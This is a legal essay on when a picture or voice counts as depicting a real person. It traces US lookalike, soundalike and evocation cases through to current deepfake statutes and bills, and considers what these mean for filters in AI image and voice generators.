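Ranking these cases by how closely the stand-in resembled the person does not reveal a cut-off like the one an engineer might set for similarity scores. Boroff looked remarkably like Allen, but his photograph did not clearly count as a picture of Allen, while a drawing with no identifiable face was enough for Newcombe's case to continue. The difference is partly procedural. Allen wanted a judge to rule that no reasonable jury could disagree with him, while Newcombe needed only to show that a reasonable jury might agree. A jury could well have decided that Boroff's photograph was a picture of Allen.

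The judges also considered different evidence. Onassis and Allen could rely on everything in the advertisements, including the famous wedding guests in her case and the film cassettes in his. In *Wendt* the trial judge had to ignore the bar and look only at the figures. A face-matching filter is similarly limited because it scores only the cropped face. It would have some chance of matching the lookalikes Reynolds and Boroff to Onassis and Allen, but the pitcher in Newcombe's case has no usable face to compare.

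Resemblance came closest to being enough in Onassis's case, where there was no name and the only written clue was the claim that the wedding was "legendary". Even there, Greenfield relied on the choice of Reynolds, her styling and the people around her. By contrast, the bandleader Guy Lombardo lost a New York case over a commercial that imitated the manner of his New Year's Eve performances, because it didn't use his name and the actor didn't look like him.

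In all four cases that went well for the person suing, the resemblance was deliberate. Dior's advertisers ordered a double of Onassis, National Video posed Boroff as Allen, Host wanted Norm and Cliff in its bars, and Coors's artist copied a photograph. That wasn't always enough, as the cropped de Gaulle shows, but it made the judges less willing to accept small differences as an excuse. Greenfield cites an earlier case in which a defendant based a poster on a costumed actress's appearance, and slight changes to the drawing did not help. By the same reasoning, changing Newcombe's shirt number would do little for Coors.

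None of these rulings settles what happens when the resemblance is accidental, as it may be with the woman on the train. California's statute applies only to someone who *knowingly* uses another person's likeness. New York's allows an injunction without proof of knowledge and reserves extra damages for knowing use, so an innocent advertiser there could in principle have to withdraw a picture. But the picture would first have to count as a picture of the person suing. Motley's rule for drawings doesn't settle whether it does, because the test is whether people can recognise the drawing's subject, which assumes that it has one. The illustrator's invented face on the book cover has no subject, although the dentist's patients would recognise her in it.

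Her reason for being stricter with lookalikes carries over to generated images. She raised the standard to protect Boroff, who needs his face to earn a living. Nobody needs the face of the woman on the train to earn a living, so a court could treat her more like a drawing and require the film star to prove less. A user who uploads her own photograph is in Boroff's position, as is anyone whose picture the generator edits.

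The user on the train would probably have broken none of these laws in any case, provided she kept the picture to herself. New York's statute covers only uses for advertising or trade, and Greenfield said that people may comment on public figures, photograph them and draw caricatures of them. In *Lohan*, the intermediate appeals court held that the game was not advertising or trade because of its story and characters, though the Court of Appeals did not need to rely on that. A company that bars realistic pictures of people without their consent therefore applies a wider rule than the publicity statutes, so it can't simply adopt the courts' results.

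### What the lookalike may do with her own face

Barbara Reynolds protested that nobody could stop her from using her own face. Her objection is powerful because she had not copied Onassis's features, and Onassis had no claim to them before she became famous. If a celebrity can keep a lookalike out of advertisements, the celebrity's fame reduces what the lookalike can earn from the face she was born with, while the celebrity gives up nothing in return. A more famous celebrity can exclude more people, because more viewers will notice the resemblance.

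Greenfield answered by comparing faces to names. Courts had long stopped people from trading under their own surnames when customers would confuse them with an established business. Someone called Findlay has as good a claim to his name as Reynolds has to her face, but a court may still stop him from using it on a shop sign. Greenfield thought the law could also limit the use of a face when someone had deliberately made a picture look like a person "much better known".

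The orders were narrow. Greenfield barred Reynolds only from posing as Onassis in commercial advertisements, and said she could use the resemblance at parties, on television and in dramatic works. Motley let Boroff work as a lookalike even in advertising, as long as the context made it completely clear that he was a lookalike and that Allen had nothing to do with the project. A bold disclaimer, the wording of the advertisement or the way the photographer staged the scene could make this clear. Motley refused to ban him from lookalike work altogether because that would interfere with his ability to earn money and express himself where nobody was likely to be confused.

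This is a good answer to the objection as far as deception goes. Reynolds's face was her own, but the picture was valuable to Dior because readers believed Onassis had been at the wedding. Without the hairdo and accessories, Reynolds would have been an unknown secretary at a party, and Greenfield's order doesn't prevent her from advertising toothpaste without them. The answer is less reassuring for someone who looks like a star without any styling. Greenfield wrote about contrived resemblance, so his order probably doesn't cover her, but a cautious advertiser might hire somebody else rather than take the risk.

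It would also be a weak answer to a right that covered mere resemblance, whether or not anyone was misled. *Wendt* and *Newcombe* come closest to such a right, since the actors and the pitcher could sue under California's right of publicity without proving that customers had been confused. But those cases involved robots and a drawing, and no other person claimed the face as his own. The people who stood to lose were the owners of the *Cheers* characters, which is a reason to worry more about creative work than about lookalikes.

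The New York statute also protected the lookalike. Boroff had agreed in writing only to one or two appearances in a single magazine, with a disclaimer. National Video also used his photograph, without a disclaimer, in a magazine for its franchisees and on display cards in its shops. Motley ruled that this violated Boroff's rights, in the same opinion that restricted his work as Allen's double.

Either judge's order would allow the teacher who looks like the film star to make her spacesuit picture. Motley's order would probably also allow her to appear in a car advertisement if a large headline made clear that she was a lookalike and that the star had no part in it. Without the headline, the same photograph could be unlawful.

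## Evoking a person without copying their face or voice

Viewers could compare the faces of Reynolds and Boroff with those of Onassis and Allen, but an advertiser can also make people think of a celebrity without showing a face at all. *Evocation* means bringing a particular person to mind through setting, costume, phrase or manner, without reproducing their face or voice. Suppose the woman on the train has her back to us, but wears the white coat and carries the red umbrella from the film star's most famous film. A face matcher would have no face to score, but the star's fans would think of her at once. American judges have dealt with such advertisements since the 1970s and have disagreed about whether evoking a person is enough to infringe their rights.

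### A driver whose face nobody could see

In 1970 the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds made a television commercial for Winston cigarettes from a stock photograph of racing cars. The car in the foreground belonged to Lothar Motschenbacher, a professional driver who earned part of his income from endorsements. He was at the wheel, but viewers couldn't see his face clearly. The company changed his number from 11 to 71, added a spoiler with "Winston" on it, and drew a speech balloon in which the driver praised the cigarettes. It changed nothing else about the car. Motschenbacher's cars were solid red, with a narrow white pinstripe that no other car had, and his number was on a white oval, where other drivers used a circle.

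In *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co* (1974), the Ninth Circuit reviewed a trial judge's ruling that the driver in a cigarette commercial was anonymous. The appeals judges agreed that nobody could recognise him from his features, but they thought people could identify him from the car. Several witnesses had recognised the car immediately and assumed that Winston sponsored it. The judges sent the case back to the trial court. They contrasted it with an earlier case in which a part-time driver sued over a magazine photograph of his overturned car. He lost because the picture mostly showed the car's underside, with no driver and no identifying marks.

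Motschenbacher's case fits the origin account easily. He had been in front of the camera, so under Newall's rule the photograph depicted him whether or not anyone noticed, and viewers who recognized him from the markings were right. In the cases that followed, the celebrity was not present.

### A phrase on a portable toilet

In 1976 a Michigan company started renting and selling "Here's Johnny" portable toilets. An announcer had introduced the comedian Johnny Carson with those words on *The Tonight Show* since 1962. The company's founder, Earl Braxton, knew this and added a second slogan, "The World's Foremost Commodian".

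Carson's case reached the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. In *Carson v. Here's Johnny Portable Toilets, Inc* (1983), the judges agreed that customers were unlikely to think Carson had approved the toilets, so he lost under the Lanham Act. But two of the three held that Braxton had violated Carson's right of publicity by exploiting his identity, even without using his full name or picture. Braxton's lawyer had conceded that Braxton probably wouldn't have chosen the phrase "Here's Johnny" if people hadn't connected it with Carson. After that decision, the trial court barred the company from using the phrase, as the Sixth Circuit recounts in *Carson v. Here's Johnny Portable Toilets, Inc* (1987).

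The majority added that Braxton could have sold "John William Carson" portable toilets without violating the right, because using Carson's legal name would not have exploited his identity as a celebrity. A filter based on a list of names would wrongly block the legal name and wrongly allow the catchphrase.

Judge Cornelia Kennedy dissented. She thought the phrase "Here's Johnny" was "merely associated" with Carson, who had neither invented it nor spoken it. It pointed to him on television because the announcer Ed McMahon drew it out in a distinctive voice just before Carson walked on, but on a toilet it was just ordinary words and a pun on "john". Kennedy accepted the ruling for Motschenbacher because his combination of markings was so unusual that anyone who reproduced it had probably copied him. Other advertisers could therefore tell what to avoid, but they couldn't look up every phrase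 that the public connects with a famous person.

Her argument about warning people is weak in Braxton's case, because he knew whose introduction he was using. It is stronger for someone who types "Here's Johnny" into an image generator while thinking of Jack Nicholson, who shouts the line through a broken door in *The Shining*.

### Two imitated voices

In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, made a series of car commercials with pop songs of the 1970s. It tried to hire the original singers and used soundalikes for the ten songs where it failed. Bette Midler's manager turned the agency down, so it hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years. The agency had a licence for the song "Do You Want To Dance" and told Hedwig to sound as much as possible like Midler's record of it. After the commercial aired, many of Hedwig's friends told her they had thought the singer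 was Midler.

A soundalike is closer to a lookalike than to the coat and umbrella on the train, because it imitates a bodily feature. These cases belong here because judges later relied on them to decide what else an advertiser could take.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988), Judge John Noonan held that California's publicity statute didn't help Midler, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's own and "likeness" in the statute meant a visual image. But he allowed Midler to sue under California's *common-law* right of publicity, which comes from judges' decisions. If Midler's voice was worth nothing to the agency, he asked, why had it approached her and then told Hedwig to imitate her? His ruling covered only the deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice in order to sell something. Midler eventually received $400,000, according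 to *J385*, a University of Oregon course page on communication law.

Nancy Sinatra had lost a similar case against the tyre company Goodyear in 1970. She argued that the public identified "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'" with her, but Goodyear had paid the copyright owner for the song and its arrangements. Midler won because she claimed only her voice, not the song.

Tom Waits, a singer with a gravelly voice, publicly refused to do commercials. In 1988 the snack company Frito-Lay advertised a new flavour of Doritos on the radio with a song modelled on his "Step Right Up", a parody of sales talk. Its agency hired Stephen Carter, who had spent ten years perfecting an imitation of Waits. The agency also recorded a safer version with another singer, but Frito-Lay chose Carter's. A jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation of his voice.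 The Ninth Circuit upheld both sums in *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc* (1992).

The defendants said they had copied Waits's style and not his voice, and Waits's lawyer agreed that anyone may copy a style. To separate the two, the trial judge told the jury to find for Waits only if it concluded that people who knew his voice thought he had performed the commercial. It was "not enough that they were reminded of plaintiff" or thought the singer sounded like him. The appeals judges relied partly on this instruction when they rejected Frito-Lay's complaint that the jury might have punished it for copying a style.

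Frito-Lay later won a case brought by Astrud Gilberto over its use of her recording of "The Girl from Ipanema". *In the Courts* (2007), from the World Intellectual Property Organization's magazine, explains that the judges did not think the song implied her endorsement, and that they left it to legislators to decide whether singers should have trademark rights in a signature performance. So although the company had paid heavily for imitating a singer's voice, it could lawfully use a singer's real voice on a licensed recording.

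### The robot at the game board

A week before those judges decided Waits's appeal, three other judges of the same court decided Vanna White's appeal. White turned the letters on the television game show *Wheel of Fortune*, which had an estimated 40 million viewers a day. Samsung had run a series of magazine advertisements set in the next century, joking that its products would still be in use. One showed a robot in a blonde wig, a long gown and large jewellery, turning a letter on what looked like the show's set. The caption read "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." Samsung and its agency called it the "Vanna White" ad. They had paid the other celebrities in the series, but White had neither agreed to the ad nor been paid for it.

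In the Ninth Circuit's *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc* (1992), all three judges agreed that the robot was not White's likeness under California's statute. Judge Alfred Goodwin contrasted the robot, which had mechanical features, with a mannequin moulded to White's precise features. He declined to say in general when a caricature or an "impressionistic resemblance" might become a likeness. The court faced that question again in *Wendt*, over the *Cheers* robots.

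White also sued under the common-law right, as Midler had. Here Goodwin and one colleague sided with her. His argument runs:

1. Courts often described the right as protecting a "name or likeness". The phrase came from a 1960 article by the legal scholar William Prosser, who was summarising the cases that had arisen so far. Prosser himself thought that someone might take a person's identity without using either.
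2. Motschenbacher, Carson and Midler had since brought cases of that kind and won at least the right to continue.
3. What matters is therefore whether an advertiser has taken someone's identity, and the method matters only as evidence of that. If the law prohibited nine methods, a clever advertiser would find a tenth.
4. A fixed list would also give the least protection to the biggest stars, because they are the easiest to evoke without a name, face or voice.

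Goodwin then had to show that this advertisement identified White. He imagined a commercial with a bald, dark-skinned male robot in black Air Jordan shoes and a red basketball uniform with the number 23. The robot dunks one-handed, with its legs spread like scissors and its tongue out. A viewer would learn little from any one of these details, but any basketball fan who saw them together would know that the commercial was about Michael Jordan.

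He went through White's features in the same way. Many women wear long gowns, blonde wigs and large jewellery. Some of them might also turn letters on a game board, perhaps while playing Scrabble, but only White did all this on the set of *Wheel of Fortune*.

The court decided only that a jury could consider the claim, not that Samsung was liable. It also let White's Lanham Act claim continue, partly because readers who knew that Samsung had paid the other celebrities might assume it had paid her. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case, and in January 1994 a jury awarded White $403,000 (Braatz, 1994, *White v. Samsung Electronics America*).

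### How features combine

In essence, Goodwin argues that dressing like the robot, turning letters on a board, and appearing on the *Wheel of Fortune* set each apply to more than one person, but only White does all three. A picture can therefore identify one person even if other people share each of its features.

Blonde hair and evening gowns often go together among actresses, models and game-show hostesses, as blonde hair and a bikini did in Lindsay Lohan's case. So if one woman in ten is blonde and one in a thousand wears an evening gown to work, the share who do both is probably higher than the one in 10,000 you get by multiplying.

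Judge Alex Kozinski dissented when the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc* (1993) before the full court. He thought that White's combination of clues was really a single clue, the game board. He argued that nobody would think of White without it, and that a monkey in a wig and gown would evoke her as well as the robot did if the board were there.

Kozinski was right that the board was the main reason viewers thought of White, but the costume also mattered. Pat Sajak hosted the show on the same set, and a robot in a suit and tie would probably have made viewers think of him. Even Kozinski's monkey wears a wig and gown. The board narrows the possibilities to the people on the show, and the costume then picks out White. Without the board, the costume could belong to millions of women, so how much a feature helps identify someone depends on which other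 features are present.

The Jordan robot is a better example for Goodwin because no single detail is essential. The shoes, the tongue and the dunk would probably still be enough to identify Jordan without the number 23. A company could test a generated picture the same way, by removing one feature at a time and asking viewers whom they think of. If they no longer recognize the person once a single prop is removed, the picture may be evoking a show or a job as much as a person.

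### Reminding people of someone

Judge Arthur Alarcón, the third judge on White's panel, accepted that the advertisement would remind anyone who saw it of White, but denied that Samsung had therefore taken her identity. In his view, the gown and the board belonged to the role of hostess, which White then filled, and any successor on the same set would also remind viewers of White. He wrote that if performers owned their roles, Gene Autry could have sued every other singing cowboy, and Johnny Weissmuller could have sued every later Tarzan.

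Alarcón also distinguished the earlier cases from White's. Winston's commercial implied that Motschenbacher was in the car, and Ford's implied that Midler was singing, but no reasonable person could mistake a metal robot for White. He also pointed out that California legislators had widened the publicity statute in 1984 by adding voice and signature, and could have added identity.

He made a good case that the picture did not depict White. The audience account supports him, because viewers took the picture to show a robot. The origin account is less clear, because the designers certainly had White in mind, but that is different from intending viewers to see her in the picture. A cartoonist who draws an empty throne the day after a king flees is making a point about the king, but the drawing shows only a throne. Samsung's joke similarly depended on White's absence, since a machine had replaced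 her.

Goodwin could accept all this because his ruling did not depend on whether Samsung had depicted White. Samsung had profited from her fame without paying her, and he thought the right of publicity existed to prevent that.

Kozinski considered that far too broad. In a dissent joined by two other judges, he objected that every famous person now had an exclusive right to "anything that reminds the viewer of her". He argued that intellectual property law prohibits particular kinds of copying and leaves everything else free. For example, a novelist may write about an idealistic young prosecutor on trial for a crime he didn't commit, even if readers think of Scott Turow's *Presumed Innocent*. He also argued that saying Samsung had "appropriated" White's identity assumed that something so vague belonged to her, which she had to prove.

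He was especially worried about parody. A parody of *Star Wars* needs a mock Luke Skywalker, who will evoke Mark Hamill. An advertiser could also get into trouble by accident, if a character in a commercial made in Florida reminded people in Reno of their local newsreader.

Goodwin had answered part of this in a footnote. He wrote that the ruling concerned only advertisements that exploit a celebrity's fame, and that the constitutional protection of free speech would defeat most claims against other kinds of parody. An advertisement with a generic hostess would have been less funny, but it would not have infringed anyone's rights.

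This limits the damage, but it comes from free-speech law rather than from Goodwin's account of identity. By that account, a comedian who played White in a television sketch would take her identity at least as fully as the robot did. A company whose image filter applied Goodwin's test to everything its users make would be adopting his broad view of identity without the free-speech limit.

### Half-worms and space reporters

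The Supreme Court of California later considered when free speech protects the use of a celebrity's likeness, in *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.* (2001). Saderup had drawn the comedy trio the Three Stooges in charcoal and made a profit of $75,000 selling the drawing on prints and T-shirts. The company that owned the Stooges' rights sued. Justice Stanley Mosk asked whether the celebrities' likeness was one of the "raw materials" of an original work or "the very sum and substance" of it. If an artist has added enough to make the work mainly their own expression, it is *transformative*, and free speech protects it. In close cases, a court can also ask whether the work's value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame.

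Saderup lost despite his skill, because he had used it to make a conventional portrait. Mosk added that the right of publicity is an economic right and does not allow celebrities to censor portrayals they dislike.

A DC Comics series featured two half-human, half-worm villains named Johnny and Edgar Autumn, who had long white hair and pale faces. One of them wore a tall black hat. Johnny and Edgar Winter, two musicians with albinism, recognised themselves and sued. In *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003), the Supreme Court of California called the characters "less-than-subtle evocations" of the brothers but unanimously held that free speech protected the comics. The brothers were only raw material for a larger story, and the half-worm characters would not satisfy a fan who wanted a picture of the musicians.

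A California appeals court reached a similar result in *Kirby v. Sega of America* (2006). Kierin Kirby, the singer of the band Deee-Lite, believed that Sega had based the video-game character Ulala on her. The court found that Ulala, a dancing reporter in twenty-fifth-century outer space, was transformative even if Sega had taken some of the character's features from Kirby.

None of these rulings overturned *White*. The judges in *Winter* accepted that the comics evoked the brothers but still protected the comics, so the cases restrict what celebrities can do about evocation and leave its definition unchanged. They also concerned works that people bought for their own sake, whereas Samsung, in *White*, was selling video recorders.

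They do suggest that the closest copies deserve the least protection. On this test, a realistic portrait of the film star with nothing added has a weaker claim to protection than a comic strip about a half-squid actress who wears her white coat. A face matcher would sort them in roughly the same way, though for a different reason. The results would differ for a realistic picture of the star in a satirical scene. The face matcher would block it along with the plain portrait, but Mosk made clear that a transformative work can include fictional portrayals and social criticism.

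### Voices from AI systems

In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices, after the actress Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded very much like her. She had turned down OpenAI's request to voice ChatGPT. On the day OpenAI demonstrated its new voice system, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the word "her", the title of a film in which Johansson voices an AI assistant. OpenAI replied that Sky was the natural voice of another actress, whom it had hired before it approached Johansson.

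This clearly resembles Midler's case, but the order of events matters. Young & Rubicam asked Midler first, then hired Hedwig and told her to imitate the record. If OpenAI's account is right, nobody asked the actress behind Sky to imitate anyone, and she could complain, as Barbara Reynolds did, that she can't use what she was born with. Altman's post still looks like the agency's "Vanna White" label in White's case, since it suggests he was happy for people to make the connection. OpenAI withdrew the voice before any court had considered whether the post was enough to establish liability.

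Midler's rule offers little to people who aren't famous. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, alleged that the AI company Lovo had cloned their voices from recordings they made for other purposes and sold the clones. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their Lanham Act claims but allowed their claims under the state's privacy statute, which protects any living person's voice. Their complaint depended on where the clones came from, so they did not have to show that the public would recognise their voices.

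Two lawsuits from 2026 concern Suno, a company whose AI system generates songs. *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the owners of Elvis Presley's music and image sued in a federal court in California in early November. They rely on copyright and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which covers AI imitations of a performer's voice, and they submitted nearly 50 recordings as examples. They want damages, an order to stop, and the destruction of unauthorised copies, including those in training data. Suno responded that it doesn't allow prompts that name particular artists or songs, and that it screens the audio and lyrics users upload.

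The songwriter Jason Isbell and several other musicians have filed a proposed class action in Massachusetts. According to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*, they accuse Suno of extracting and exploiting musicians' "identifying attributes". The claims in both suits are still allegations.

A user can get around a ban on artists' names by describing a sound, for example a deep Southern voice with a slapback echo and a 1950s rhythm section. If the result merely sounds like a rockabilly record from 1956, it copies a style, which anyone may do under the rule in Waits's case. But if people who know Presley's records believe that he is singing, it imitates his voice. A claim to "identifying attributes" could cover more than a claim to a voice, much as White's claim to an identity covered more than a claim to a likeness.

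### What a filter would catch

A face matcher would probably let Samsung's robot through, because it would either find no face or find one that didn't closely match White's photograph. It would let Motschenbacher's car and Carson's catchphrase through for the same reason. Goodwin's warning about the tenth method also applies to the company running the filter, since a user who learns that it checks faces can ask for an image of the person from behind.

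A filter could use a model that interprets whole pictures to judge whether an output would remind viewers of a real person. It would catch the robot, but it would also catch many images that nobody should want to block. Suppose the teacher uploads her own photograph and asks to appear in a black dress and pearls outside a jeweller's window. Most people who know *Breakfast at Tiffany's* will think of Audrey Hepburn. A bowler hat, a cane and a small moustache will remind people of Charlie Chaplin, whoever is wearing them. Parody and homage depend on viewers making such connections, so the more successful they were, the more likely the filter would be to block them.

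The instruction to the jury in Waits's case suggests a narrower question, which is whether viewers would believe that the picture shows the person. The likely results for some of the cases so far are:

| Picture | Does the face match? | Does it remind viewers of the person? | Would viewers believe it shows the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onassis's double at the Dior wedding | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
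| Motschenbacher's car, driver's face hidden | No | Yes, for racing fans | Yes, for racing fans |
| White's robot | No | Yes | No |
| The Autumn brothers | Probably not | Yes, for the Winters' fans | No |
| The teacher dressed like Hepburn | Probably not | Yes | No |

Of the three questions, only the one about what viewers would believe distinguishes the hidden driver from the robot. Asking it would also catch a sexual picture of a woman whose face is turned away but whose tattoos and bedroom everyone recognises from the film star's posts. Those details would identify the star just as the pinstripe and oval identified Motschenbacher, and the harm to her would be much the same as if her face were showing.

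Asking the narrower question protects people less. Samsung could have run its advertisement without paying the person it evoked, and a user could humiliate someone with a cartoon that everyone knows is about her. A company might still want to block that cartoon, but it could use its harassment rules, which depend on the picture's effect on her and don't require it to depict her.

That question is also harder to answer. Viewers might see the white coat and red umbrella and think the woman on the train with her back turned is the star, or a fan dressed as her. A caption could settle which she is, but the user might not write one until the picture has left the generator.

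## Who has to recognise the person

Racing fans who saw the Winston commercial would have believed that Motschenbacher was in the red car, while most other viewers would have seen an anonymous driver. Whether viewers would believe that a picture shows a particular person therefore depends on who the viewers are. They can identify the person only if they already know her face or have something to compare the picture with.

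Legislators have recently tried to write the test into statutes. Their versions differ on who must recognise the person, how realistic the image must be, and how to treat accidental resemblance.

### A viewer with the naked eye

California's publicity statute, *Civil Code section 3344*, covers the knowing use of someone's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness to advertise or sell things. A photograph counts only if the person in it is "readily identifiable", meaning that "one who views the photograph with the naked eye can reasonably determine" that it shows the person complaining about its use.

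The viewer doesn't need to have seen the plaintiff before, because a juror can compare the photograph with her directly. The test therefore works for people whom hardly anyone would recognise, and the California Court of Appeal held in *KNB Enterprises v. Matthews* (2000) that the statute isn't limited to celebrities. Someone who isn't famous can still claim the minimum of $750.

The words "naked eye" presumably rule out both a match that only software can find and a face so small that viewers have to enlarge it.

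The definition fits generated pictures poorly because it concerns photographs of a person, and nobody was photographed to make the picture of the woman on the train. A court would more likely ask whether her picture is a "likeness". The statute doesn't define that word, so judges had to decide for themselves whether robots and drawings count, and a caricature can sometimes qualify.

Someone in a photographed crowd can't complain unless the picture singles her out. A filter needs a similar rule. If each invented face has a 9.5% chance of matching somebody in a gallery of 100,000, a stadium scene with 50 such faces has an over 99% chance of containing at least one match, even though no viewer would pick anyone out.

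### A reasonable person looking at an intimate picture

The federal *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate pictures without consent, whether they are real or forged. The Congressional Research Service notes that it also gives online platforms duties that the Federal Trade Commission enforces. The Act defines a *digital forgery* as a computer-made intimate picture of an identifiable individual that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish from an authentic picture of that individual.

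The viewer in this test has to judge whether the picture looks like a real photograph, and whether it looks like a photograph of this particular woman. A stranger can make the first judgment, but can make the second only by comparing the picture with real photographs of her. A reasonable person who had never met the dentist could believe a fake of her was a real photograph and still have no idea who she was.

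Congress defined "identifiable individual" separately. The picture must show the person's face, likeness or some other distinguishing characteristic, such as a unique birthmark. Only a woman's family, partners and close friends would know her by a birthmark, so Congress can hardly have meant that strangers must be able to name her. The sexual picture of the film star with her face turned away and her tattoos showing would probably meet the definition too.

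A cartoon would not meet the definition, however cruel or recognisable it was, because nobody would mistake it for a photograph. The definition has no special rule for chance resemblance. A user who publishes a picture of an invented woman without knowing that the dentist exists has probably not knowingly published a forgery of her. If the dentist's former husband found the picture and reposted it as a picture of her, he would have a much weaker excuse, though a court might still have to decide whether she "appears" in it.

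### Two European definitions

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a *deep fake* as generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". It doesn't say whether the viewer must know whom the picture resembles. The definition also doesn't require the picture to be intended to show that person, so a picture that resembles a star by accident seems to fall within it, while an obvious cartoon does not.

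The breadth does less harm than it might, because the usual consequence is a label. Labelling a picture that turns out to resemble nobody does little harm, whereas blocking it deprives the user of it. A business or public body that publishes a deep fake must disclose that AI made or altered it. The duty is lighter for evidently artistic or satirical work and does not apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

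Denmark's government took a different approach in 2025, when it proposed amending the country's copyright act. Its draft would let people object when somebody publishes a realistic, digitally generated imitation of their appearance or voice without consent. The protection would cover everyone, famous or not, until 50 years after death, with exceptions for caricature, satire and parody. The draft's key term, "imitation", ordinarily implies that something was copied. On that reading, the illustrator who invented a face like the dentist's has imitated nobody, even though the dentist's patients would recognise her on the book cover.

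### A digital replica under the NO FAKES Act

The *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a US Senate bill, would give every individual a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. The bill defines a *digital replica* as a new, computer-generated representation that is "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable" as a particular individual, in a work where that individual did not actually appear or where someone has materially altered what the individual did.

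The bill's definition doesn't specify who must find the person "readily identifiable". California's statute uses the same phrase, and its test is whether a viewer who can compare the photograph with the person complaining could identify her. A court might adopt that test. It might equally ask whether the general public would recognise her, or whether people who know her would. If only the general public counted, almost no image of a private person would qualify as a replica, and the bill gives the right to everyone, which counts against that reading.

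Under the bill, someone who publishes a replica is not liable if the resemblance is "purely coincidental" and either the real person has not achieved public recognition or her voice or likeness has no commercial value. An advertiser who used the invented face from the book cover could rely on this rule against the dentist, but not against the film star if the face happened to be hers, because she is publicly recognised and her likeness has commercial value.

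This wording also suggests that a coincidental lookalike can be a digital replica, since otherwise nobody would need a special limit on liability for one. The drafters evidently thought that a picture could be readily identifiable as someone to whom it had no connection. This view is close to the audience account of depiction. Under it, Putnam's ant would have produced a replica of Churchill if its tracks had been computer-generated and highly realistic.

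Individuals are liable only if they know, or deliberately avoid knowing, that the material is an unauthorised replica, and they can avoid liability by removing it as soon as feasible after they find out. The user who posts the picture of the woman on the train would therefore not be liable at first. Once the star's lawyers wrote to her, she would probably have to take it down, even if she could prove from her prompt that she hadn't asked for anyone in particular.

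If the teacher who looks like the star posted her spacesuit picture, she would be in a stranger position than Barbara Reynolds, who could still appear as herself at parties and on television. The picture is computer-generated and highly realistic, many people would readily identify it as the star, and the star did not appear in it. The limit for coincidence does not help, because the star is famous. The teacher could answer that the picture is a replica of her, made with her own authority, and a court would have good reason to accept this. But the definition requires only that the picture be identifiable as an individual, and this one is identifiable as two people.

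The dentist, by contrast, would have no claim under the bill if a generator put her double in a pornographic scene and the resemblance was a coincidence. The bill removes its exceptions for news, satire and documentary when a replica shows sexually explicit conduct, but it keeps the limit for coincidental resemblance. She might still dispute that the resemblance was "purely" coincidental if her photographs had been in the training data. A disclaimer that any resemblance is accidental would not count as evidence against her.

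| Law or proposal | Who is the viewer? | How realistic? | Chance resemblance | Cartoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California section 3344 | For photographs, anyone who can compare picture and person by eye | No set level for a "likeness" | Outside the statute unless the use is knowing | Possibly covered |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | A reasonable person | Indistinguishable from authentic | No special rule, but publication must be knowing | Not covered |
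| EU AI Act | "A person" | Would falsely appear authentic | Apparently covered, usually by a labelling duty | Not covered if obvious |
| Danish draft of 2025 | Not specified | Realistic | Probably outside, if "imitation" implies copying | Not covered |
| NO FAKES Act | Not specified | Highly realistic | Covered only for people with public recognition and commercial value | Not covered |

Four of the five would not filter out the cartoon of the politician with the huge chin. A filter that applied its identity rule only to realistic pictures would have the same limit, and it would avoid caricatures, which face-recognition networks score badly.

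### The free-speech objection

The NO FAKES Act is not law. The bill introduced on 20 May 2026 was the fourth version in roughly three years, counting a 2023 discussion draft, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June. That day, the committee also adopted an amendment that added the limit for coincidental resemblance to people who aren't famous, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn's office described the vote as unanimous, although four senators said the bill still needed work, mostly to protect free speech.

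One of them was Ted Cruz of Texas. On 30 September, Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any single senator can stop, and Cruz objected. *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (Raw Story, 2026), citing Politico, reports that he asked whether the bill could apply to satire from *The Onion* or the AI-generated pictures that Donald Trump shares. His objection blocked the request, but the Senate can still pass the bill. If Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will have to start again.

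The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had signed a letter asking the committee not to advance the bill in that form. Joe Mullin of the foundation argues in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* (2026) that the bill would make lawful commentary and satire easier to suppress.

Blackburn replied that the bill does not threaten free speech and targets scams that would plainly be illegal offline. Chris Coons of Delaware, who wrote it with her, said that after its hearings and committee revisions it was the most "ready-to-go" AI bill, and told the committee that it was a real compromise. The sponsors can also point to the bill's exemptions for bona fide news, commentary, criticism, satire and parody, which would protect *The Onion* if a court applied them sensibly.

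However, a platform would usually decide before any court did. Under the bill, the person shown, or someone acting for her, can send a notice identifying her and the picture, and the platform must remove the picture as soon as feasible to keep its legal protection. To get it back, the user must send a counter-notice with a physical signature that a notary has witnessed in person, make a statement under penalty of perjury, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. Unless the other side has sued, the platform can then restore the picture after at least 14 days, when a joke about the week's news has lost most of its value.

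Platforms that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work, or the injured person's actual damages plus the platform's profits from the picture, whichever is greater. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that this would encourage platforms to remove lawful material, although YouTube and TikTok support the bill.

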